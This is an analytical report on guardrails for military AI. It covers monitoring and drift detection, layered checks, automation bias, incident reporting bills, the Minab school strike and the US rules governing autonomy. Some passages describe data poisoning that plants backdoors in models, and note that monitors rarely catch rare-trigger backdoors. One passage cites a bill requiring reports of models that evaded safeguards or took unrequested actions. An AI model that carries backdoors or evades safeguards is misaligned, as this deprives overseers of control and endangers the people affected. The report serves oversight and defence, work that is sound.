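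Simple physics gives the last safe moment to pull out of a dive fairly precisely. An aircraft diving at angle γ and speed v that pulls up at five times the force of gravity loses roughly v²(1 − cos γ)/4g in height, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, that is about 210 metres, plus any height lost while rolling upright. The aircraft is also falling 125 metres every second, so a small delay matters.

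Pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, so a collision-avoidance system that took over too early would spoil their attacks. Air Force Magazine reported that Auto GCAS, in its first save, pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing run a split second before impact. It also saved a trainee who had passed out under high acceleration. The trainee later met the squadron that had tested the system (Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*).

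The system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those recoveries were independent, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below about one in 560. But recoveries on the same flight shared an aircraft and probably much of the terrain, and counting only the flights gives a bound of one in 34. Use in service has added stronger evidence. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. That count is undated and may now be higher, since the system was still in service on F-16s in March 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

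Planning and targeting have no safety limit as clear as an aircraft's height above the ground, which instruments can measure. No instrument on a drone measures whether a building is a clinic. A monitor that could tell would be a better classifier than the one it was monitoring, so the army would use it to replace that classifier.

A pilot about to hit the ground also has a recovery maneuver that is nearly always right. Holding fire is usually the safest fallback in targeting, but a missile launcher that troops don't attack may fire on a city. A plan to evacuate a town under attack may have no safe fallback, because carrying it out, delaying it and cancelling it could all lead to deaths.

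Some limits can be measured, such as those on a weapon's position or the time since launch. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would permit certain weapons only within set limits of time, place and conditions. A weapon that couldn't complete an engagement within those limits would have to end it or get further input from an operator. Such limits could keep a drone out of the next town, but they wouldn't help it identify which trucks inside the permitted area are carrying civilians.

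### Why layers help less than multiplication suggests

Armed forces can combine these limits, and the usual argument for doing so is multiplication. If each of two checks misses 10 per cent of errors, together they should miss 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. That is true only if the checks fail independently. In general:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

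Suppose an assistant mislabels 1,000 buildings. Of these errors, 900 are easy to spot, and each check misses 2 per cent of them. The other 100 are hard to spot, perhaps because the records are old and trees hide the building, and each check misses 82 per cent of them. Each check alone misses 18 easy errors and 82 hard ones, or 10 per cent of the total.

| Checks | Errors missed if the checks were independent | Errors missed in this example |
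|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 10 | 68 |
| Three | 1 | 55 |

The second check misses 68 per cent of the errors that got past the first, and a third check adds little. The army could instead choose a second check that uses a different source of information, such as a scout on the ground who misses 10 per cent of both easy and hard errors. Only ten errors would then get past both checks, the same number the multiplication gave.

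Checks tend to fail together when they use the same records or are models trained on similar data. An enemy makes this worse by looking for cases that every check misses. People may also check less carefully when they know another check follows. To measure how well its checks work together, an army should plant known errors and count how many get past all of them, because multiplying the separate miss rates could give a figure that is far too low.

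### Monitoring after fielding

Monitors have to watch for changes in both the system and the world. To detect changes in the system, engineers can test it every night on a few hundred cases with known answers. If it normally gets 196 of 200 right and one night gets 185, someone has probably changed the model, its instructions or the software around it. A language model's answers vary a little from run to run, so engineers should repeat the test before acting on a surprising result.

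Known cases can't reveal drift, the loss of accuracy as real conditions move away from those in the training data, because the cases stay the same. Finding drift takes a fresh random sample of real outputs and reviewers who can establish the right answers. A control chart then helps them tell a real change from bad luck. If the normal error rate is p and reviewers check n outputs a week, the usual upper limit is:

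p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

With a normal error rate of 3 per cent and 400 outputs a week, the limit is about 5.6 per cent. Reviewers expect 12 errors a week and raise the alarm at 23. False alarms will occur less than once in five years. If the true rate rises to 5 per cent, the chart has about a 28 per cent chance of raising the alarm each week, so detection takes between three and four weeks on average. Reviewers would find the change sooner with a larger sample, but checking 400 outputs at five minutes each already takes 33 hours a week, nearly a full-time job.

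The sample also has to be random. Reviewers who check only the buildings that troops later visited will learn little about the rest. Engineers can get an earlier, cruder warning by watching for changes such as darker pictures or lower classifier scores. Neither method is likely to detect a backdoor with a rare trigger.

| Known cases | Fresh sample | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
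| Worse | Worse | The model or software changed | Return to the earlier version |
| Unchanged | Worse | Conditions changed, or records went out of date | Restrict use to familiar conditions and update the records |
| Worse | Unchanged | A change that hasn't yet affected current work | Return to the earlier version and investigate |

Engineers can return to an earlier version of a model, called rollback, only if they have kept its weights, standing instructions and software, and a dated copy of the document collection. If a company hosts the model, the army's contract should require the company to keep the old version, because the army can't return to it once the company withdraws it. The earlier version may be easier to attack, and it will contain the same backdoor if the poisoning predates that version. Rollback also won't restore a cancelled flight or remove a false summary that someone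 has already copied into a plan.

A useful log of an AI agent's work records the model version, the full input, every document retrieved, the output, each action and the person who approved it. If an analyst finds that a retrieved passage about a bridge is false, investigators can search the log for every answer that used it and warn the people who received those answers. The agent should not be able to edit its own log. The log also needs strong protection because it holds questions and documents from many operations in one place. Senator Gillibrand's June bill would require logs, continuous monitoring and fallback procedures before the Pentagon could approve AI for uses such as lethal targeting.

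### Retraining on field data

When monitoring shows drift, the obvious remedy is to retrain the model on recent field data, but this gives an enemy another chance to poison the training data. An enemy could even provoke the retraining by repainting its vehicles until the classifier's accuracy fell, so that engineers would collect pictures it had staged to corrupt the model.

Small amounts of poisoned data can also build up. Suppose an enemy gets 50 poisoned pictures into each month's data and a filter catches 90 per cent of them. Five get through each month, or 60 in a year if the engineers keep the old data. A similar number of poisoned examples was enough to plant a simple backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. A classifier might need more or fewer, but a filter that works well in any one month may still let too many through over a year.

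Engineers can reduce the risk by holding back new data until someone has checked its source and labels. They can then train a candidate model while the old one stays in service, and compare the two on tests that use no field data. These steps take time, and until they are finished, users must either keep using the drifting model or go without it.

Removing poison after training is much harder than keeping it out. Training changes the weights in steps:

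wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇loss(batchₜ; wₜ)

Here wₜ is the set of weights before step t, η is the learning rate and ∇loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If batch 10 contained poison, it changed the weights from which every later step started, so engineers can't subtract its effect from the finished model. A neural network has no row of examples like the fruit sorter's, from which they could delete the five bad photographs.

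Corrective training may leave part of a backdoor in place, so the reliable method is to restore the weights saved before the first poisoned example and repeat the later training without the suspect data. This requires saved weights from each stage of training and a record of when each example was added. Partition-and-vote reduces the amount of retraining. If all the poisoned data went into one of 100 shares, engineers have to retrain only one of the 100 models.

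### Reporting incidents

Engineers need to hear about a fault before they can fix it. In a summary of its draft fiscal 2027 defence act, the House Armed Services Committee described a Pentagon programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The law firm Wiley Rein noted in June, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), that the federal government had no comprehensive programme of this kind.

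The House draft defines an incident as any event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, could foreseeably do so, operates outside its approved guardrails or performs materially worse. This includes near misses, such as an analyst noticing at the last minute that a "depot" is a clinic. Near misses are worth collecting because they can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. People may hide them if they expect punishment, so the draft protects disclosures by service members, civilian staff and contractors. Wiley Rein warned that contractors may find this protection weak, since it ensures only that a good-faith report won't by itself lead to action against their contracts.

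A Senate bill concentrates on the companies that supply the models. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight of in-use*, described the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a proposal from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Gillibrand, a Democrat. The defence secretary would have 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. The companies would have to tell the Pentagon about:

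- their security practices, and who has access to model weights and training
- suspected incidents, including theft or sabotage of data or models
- cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took actions nobody had asked for

Each company would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. It would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour in a model within seven days of discovering that the issue was material.

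A company could spend a month deciding whether an odd behaviour was material and still meet that last deadline. Seven days is also a long time in a war. A targeting system that produced 500 outputs a day would produce 3,500 before the report was due, so the army would still need its own monitoring and the ability to switch the system off. The certificates would cover the accuracy of the company's information, not the safety of its model. The $100 million threshold could exclude small firms that label pictures or build adapters, although either kind of firm could poison a model.

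Gillibrand's June bill defines an incident more specifically, to include poisoning of, or unauthorised changes to, training data, document collections, standing instructions, safety filters and monitoring systems. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Jackson of Texas offered in June, would have the Pentagon issue guidance on insider threats but states that contractors need not follow it.

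When Vincent reported on the Banks–Gillibrand bill on 8 October 2026, it was still a proposal, and its deadlines bound nobody.

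## The person who checks the machine's output

A human reviewer may still catch an error that permissions, filters and automatic checks have all let through. How often that happens depends on what the reviewer has to work with.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an AI assistant lists a clinic as a vehicle depot, and a reviewer has to approve the entry before planners can put it on a strike list. To catch and stop the error, the reviewer needs time, independent information, authority to refuse, and knowledge of how the assistant fails.

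A reviewer who checks the database the assistant used will find the same "depot" entry, even with an extra hour to look. A photograph from last week might show ambulances outside, but a reviewer with 30 seconds may never open it. Paperwork can also weaken a reviewer's authority, since a captain who has to justify refusals in writing, but not approvals, will probably refuse less often. A reviewer who knows that the assistant doesn't account for the age of its records will look at the date first.

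### Minutes per target

If a headquarters has to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a single review cell working without a break has 1.4 minutes per target, and twenty cells working in parallel have 29 minutes. If a proper check takes two hours, the headquarters needs 84 cells, each staffed around the clock.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations, or 5 per cent, are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors let 10 through, while reviewers who catch 30 per cent let 35 through. These rates are invented, and the share of wrong recommendations can be far higher when real targets are rare, as with the launcher classifier. The catch rate also doesn't count the correct recommendations that reviewers reject. If they reject a tenth of the 950 correct ones, they lose 95 real targets.

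Faster software could in principle give reviewers more time. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, as saying that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. A tool that collects the data in seconds would leave them almost all of that time for judgement, unless commanders gave them more targets to review.

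### Too much trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated the first kind of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flying task and 80 students. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the same events among students without an aid.

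*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with 558 members of the public. Participants saw pictures from a simulated drone, decided whether each showed an enemy or civilians, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

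Expertise helps people catch a machine's errors, but not enough of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI. The most experienced group rated 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced group rated 80 and 20 per cent correctly.

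Language models produce the same effect. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a course in using AI worked through six cases with a model's advice. The half whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73 per cent, while the others scored 85 per cent.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people who could consult a chatbot. When the chatbot was right, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without it, and when the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 15 points lower. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback made the effect smaller but did not remove it, so telling reviewers to be careful is unlikely to be enough.

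### Too little trust

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from an AI or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were somewhat averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make over-reliance worse.

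*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found no automation bias among Dutch civil servants. The 1,345 participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert, and two earlier experiments with 1,509 other participants gave the same result. However, this comparison would not detect people who defer too much to both. The civil servants also took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped tax officials wrongly accuse parents of fraud, which may have made them warier than usual.

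A reviewer who trusts a good tool too little can waste it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it 74 per cent, but GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Many of the doctors using GPT-4 evidently disregarded good advice. In a headquarters, a reviewer who has dismissed ten false warnings might also dismiss an eleventh, correct warning that a "depot" is a clinic.

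Serving soldiers appear less often in these experiments than students and doctors. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed senior officers at two war colleges and reported in *Trust but Verify* (2024) that they were hesitant about working with AI. The survey measured attitudes, and an officer who is sceptical on a questionnaire may still click "approve" at three in the morning. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that rushed testing contributes to both over-trust and under-trust, because operators tend to defer to fluent, precise recommendations but learn to bypass a model whose faults nobody has mapped.

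### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles and can fire at them with little human involvement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a US battery destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and on 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The main findings on these shootdowns are public, unlike those of the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab strike.

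According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its Tornado inquiry, the Patriot's software classified the returning jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, wasn't working. The crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so they also lacked a full picture of the air traffic. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats, not false alarms. The inquiry judged that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

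The crew had the authority to hold fire, but did not have enough time, information or knowledge of the system's faults to use that authority well. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It credited the system with nine successful engagements of ballistic missiles. The other two of the eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft. The board noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties over some 60 Patriot units. That gave the system millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate could kill someone. The board recommended better identification and more control by operators.

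### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

The 2026 campaign against Iran put reviewers under similar strain on a much larger scale. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help and had struck 13,000 within 38 days. That averages 342 a day, which would give a single review cell about four minutes per target.

According to CSIS, Maven's computer-vision models mark possible targets in drone or satellite video with yellow boxes. A user can select one, compare the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by distance, fuel and time, and order the strike from the same display. In 2024 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was feeding Maven data from 179 sources. In exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. That saves labour, but it also removes many of the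 people who might have noticed a mistake.

Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language functions, such as summarising documents and looking for patterns across thousands of detections. Accounts of its role in choosing targets differ. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest. Both accounts could be true if Claude summarised and ranked records that other software had chosen, but no public log shows whether it worked this way.

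Published accuracy figures for Maven are old, and newer models may do better. Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures cover recognising objects in pictures, whereas the campaign's best-known error came from a record of what a building was used for.

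### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and reported that two cruise missiles had hit the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other death counts range from 156 to at least 175.

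The Minab school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) describes satellite images from years before the attack that showed new walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst recorded the changes in 2019, in what The Decoder called "a note nobody ever saw". The note was in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

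The reported cause was therefore outdated data. None of these accounts suggests that an enemy poisoned the data or hijacked a model, and defences against poisoning would not have prevented the strike. The old entry needed updating, but a digital signature on it would still have been valid because nobody had altered it.

The reports disagree more about how much AI contributed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) cites former officials who said the compound would have been on a target list that people had compiled over decades. Reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare new images with old ones, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Without that comparison, they had little reason to doubt the record.

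By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review were giving Bloomberg a fuller account, which EconoTimes summarised. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack, and some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the specialists' role. The two accounts are compatible, since people left a false entry in the database and the software passed it on with a recommendation that made it look freshly checked.

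Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), an account of US reports on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A spokesperson for Palantir, which builds Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both statements are accurate, the reviewers were relying on a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide.

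Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). He also said that a human makes the final decision. Bloomberg's sources likewise said that Maven informed people and did not order the strike. But a person's approval adds little protection if their only information comes from the same wrong record.

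The UN mission's findings are the main official ones available to the public. The mission blamed outdated target data, as heise online (2026) reported, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon assigned its own inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. Lawmakers said the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had held it since, according to Egypt Independent. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted to restrict Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he released it, Amnesty International USA noted. It was still unpublished on 26 November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the campaign. The claim that staff relied too much on AI therefore rests on unnamed officials, while the evidence for outdated target data is much stronger.

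### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues had people judge fictional criminal defendants. Wrong advice from a supposed AI reduced their accuracy most when they saw it before judging for themselves. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested 199 people and found that designs that made them think before accepting advice reduced over-reliance. Participants liked those designs least, so staff at a busy headquarters would be tempted to switch them off.

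A reviewer's first judgement has to affect the outcome. Holbrook's participants also decided first, then abandoned their answers when a robot disagreed. A headquarters could instead lock the reviewer's answer and send every disagreement to a third person. Suppose the only labels are "military" and "protected", the assistant labels about 95 per cent of 1,000 buildings correctly, the reviewer labels about 90 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 140 buildings and both be wrong about roughly five, which won't reach the third person. If both rely on the same outdated database, they will make the same mistake far more often.

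### Showing the sources

Software can display the evidence beside each recommendation. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023), which reports five studies with 731 participants, found that explanations did help when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the problem.

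A paragraph explaining why a building is probably a depot may therefore do more harm than good. A reviewer would learn more from two photographs with their dates in large type, one from when an analyst last confirmed the building's use and one from this month. For Minab, the older photograph might have shown a military compound and the newer one a school playground. Ordinary software could also block any entry that nobody has confirmed within a set period.

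AI could supply some of the independent information. Albergotti reports that the school appeared in Iranian business listings, and argues that a closer look at satellite images, or just an internet search, could have prevented the disaster. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for tools that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

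### Planting errors

People are bad at finding things that seldom appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for objects in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. Making an assistant more accurate can likewise cause its reviewers to miss a larger share of its errors, because they see fewer of them and get out of the habit of looking.

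Airport security services keep screeners alert by having software insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A headquarters could likewise plant errors in its everyday review queue, not only in exercises. If reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 70 per cent, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 82 per cent. The planted errors, such as an outdated label with otherwise convincing records, have to be as hard to spot as real ones.

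Planting false targets in a live system is dangerous, since one that a reviewer misses could end up on a strike list. Separate software has to remove every planted entry before anything leaves the queue, and a headquarters that can't guarantee this should plant errors only in exercises. The headquarters also has to check real strikes afterwards. Lewis considers the lack of such checks the biggest risk, because without them nobody can tell whether a tool is making things better or worse.

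### Limiting the pace

None of these remedies works if the reviewer has only 1.4 minutes. A headquarters can work out how long a proper check takes and limit the number of targets to match. If a check takes two hours, twenty cells working around the clock can review 240 targets a day. A commander who wants 480 then has to find twenty more cells rather than halve the time for each check.

A limit like this will let some enemy weapons survive long enough to be used. The danger is greatest with mobile launchers, which may leave within minutes, so a commander might keep a few experienced cells free for them. A building that has been on a list for years can usually wait another day, and reviewers can recheck it in peacetime. At two hours an entry, twenty cells could recheck 10,000 old entries in about six weeks.

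## Who may approve, waive or stop a system

A commander who caps reviews at 240 targets a day can lift the cap tomorrow, and so can a successor who never learned why it was there. Some guardrails hold up better under pressure, depending largely on what kind of rule they are and who can waive them.

### Five kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Example | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A major weapon can't enter full production before operational testing | Congress, unless the law contains its own waiver |
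| Presidential memorandum | NSPM-11, on AI in national security | The president, by signing another |
| Department directive | Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons | The defence secretary or deputy |
| Contract term | A ban on using a model for mass surveillance | Both parties together, or the Pentagon by ending the contract |
| Local practice | Two hours for each target check | The commander |

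Presidential memorandums can be short-lived. President Biden signed one on AI in national security in October 2024, and an accompanying framework listed uses that agencies must not pursue. Nineteen months later, President Trump cancelled both by signing NSPM-11.

A statute is much harder to change, but officials can sometimes get much of what they want without changing it. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command for drones and robotic systems, which needs authorisation from Congress. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the project's leaders as writing that, without legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Delegation wouldn't create the command in law, but it could give its staff some of the same powers.

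Contract terms rank below directives, but the Pentagon can't change them without the company's agreement. This helps explain why the fiercest argument over military AI in 2026 was about a contract.

### What each US body can block

| Who | Can block | Has little say over |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Funding, and anything that needs new legal authority | Daily use, which it usually learns about afterwards |
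| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Operational tests of a major weapon, until the test plan is adequate | Whether the Pentagon buys a weapon that did badly |
| Officials who authorise software on a network | Connecting a tool, or keeping it connected | Whether the tool's answers are right |
| Senior officials named in Directive 3000.09 | Developing or fielding certain autonomous weapons | Software that recommends targets to people |
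| Lawyers who review new weapons | Buying a weapon that would be illegal | Mistakes made with a legal one |
| Commanders | Use of a tool by their own units | Use by anyone else |

Of those in the table, only the commander has the job of deciding whether a chatbot is accurate enough to help plan a strike, and the commander may have no test results to go on. The network officials come closest, since they see every tool before it goes live and can disconnect it later. But their approval, called an authorisation to operate, is mainly about cybersecurity, so a model that mistakes clinics for depots could still get it.

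The official responsible for a system can also change. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported that Hegseth had issued a memo putting uncrewed systems under a new "direct reporting portfolio manager". A later memo could undo this.

### The January 2026 strategy

In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, Hegseth described military AI as a race and ordered the department to remove whatever slows it down. The strategy's list of "blockers" includes contracting and hiring rules, but also authorisations to operate and "test and evaluation and certification".

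Hegseth told CDAO to get the newest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for future model purchases. The strategy sets no minimum amount of testing for those 30 days, but it doesn't cancel existing test rules either. An office that hasn't finished testing by day 30 must therefore reconcile the deadline with those rules.

The Barrier Removal Board is one way to reconcile them. The under secretary for research and engineering convenes it monthly, and it can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. If a programme has no time to assemble the independent test set that the Pentagon's test manual requires, the board could let it go ahead without one, because the manual isn't a statute. The board could not waive the law on operational testing of major weapons. Most of the guardrails described so far come from manuals, guidebooks and policies,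 so the board could waive them.

There is a decent case for such a board, because some requirements are out of date and some make five offices repeat the same check. Without an official way to drop a rule, people may ignore it and leave no record. However, the under secretary who runs the board also receives the monthly reports on how fast the leading AI projects are moving. An official who is responsible for speed will find it harder to refuse a waiver than one who is responsible for test results. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its decisions, set an end date for a waiver or name the person who accepts the risk.

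Hegseth also gave the department 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under such a term, a supplier can't forbid a use that the law allows, so the remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's own rules.

The order that comes closest to covering staged trials is a single sentence, in which Hegseth directs CDAO to establish criteria for "robust experimentation". It has no deadline, although other orders in the memo have deadlines ranging from 7 to 180 days. It also doesn't say what the criteria should cover, such as a human baseline or a rule for ending a failed trial. The strategy is more specific about how to judge success. CDAO must measure how much people use each system and how it affects missions, and future funding will depend mainly on those figures. Heavy use would count in a tool's favour even if the tool was often wrong,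 unless the measure of mission effect picked up the errors.

### NSPM-11

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

A missile-launcher classifier is reliable, in the memorandum's sense, if it does what users require without failure under given conditions, such as summer daylight. It is robust if it maintains a level of performance in varied conditions, including ones outside its intended use, such as snow. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives, as engineers might do by training an assistant to prefer recent records over old ones. Controllability is the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it, which requires logs, people to read them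 and a way to switch the system off.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. An assistant that readily learns to prefer recent records is steerable, but it will still identify a clinic as a depot if the newest record is wrong. The definitions contain no numbers, so an agency has to decide what failure rate counts as reliable. The word "designed" also weakens the duty, since it is easier to show that engineers meant a system to be robust than to measure whether it is.

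The memorandum calls for rigorous testing of security and function. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods to two White House officials. A separate plan for computing facilities should include a test range for national security AI.

Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps with testing as well as control, since a supplier couldn't quietly replace an approved version with an untested one. But it could also delay the repair of a dangerous fault, because the supplier would need approval first.

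In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil-liberties group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does make commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting those rights at every level of command. It also states, as such memorandums usually do, that it creates no right enforceable in court, so a person harmed by a breach would have to sue under some other law.

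### Which deadlines the government met

Counting from 5 June, the 90-day tasks were due on 3 September and the 120-day tasks on 3 October.

| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09 |
| 3 September | Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems |
| 3 September | Issue a classified annex |
| 3 September | Plan computing facilities, including the test range |
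| 3 October | Submit standard test methods |
| 3 October | Draft baseline security practices for AI |
| 3 October | Change buying rules to bring in new models faster |
| 3 October | Start a training curriculum, and exchanges of data and models between agencies |

The public record doesn't confirm that the government finished any of these tasks on time. Some could be complete without outsiders knowing, because the annex is secret and the White House reviews the test methods before any publication. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil on 31 August, which fits the aim of buying from several companies but doesn't prove that it changed its buying process, as the order required.

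The rewrite of Directive 3000.09 attracted the most attention. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as central to an argument in Washington about whether the rules for AI in warfare are adequate. No reliable public report of a new version had appeared by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon might have issued one quietly, but the earlier versions were public, so the long silence suggests the new one was late.

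### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that NSPM-11 sets the directive's first fixed revision schedule, with a review every year.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

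Three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development starts and again before fielding. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems that a person supervises, such as those that protect a base from incoming missiles. Air defences like the Patriot generally fit the exemption, although the shootdowns of 2003 involved a supervised defensive system.

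The boundary between the two kinds of weapon isn't always clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks. When the drones arrive 20 minutes later, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected. The article also describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, though operators use them with a person approving each strike. A change in local practice could make such a drone an autonomous weapon without any change to its software.

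The directive also leaves out most of the AI that the Pentagon now relies on in war. In the Minab strike, people selected the target, so the weapon wasn't autonomous, and Maven's reported role wouldn't have triggered the senior review. *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but it could bring thousands of ordinary databases and mapping programs under a review meant for weapons. The new definition would therefore need some test of how much the software influences the choice of target.

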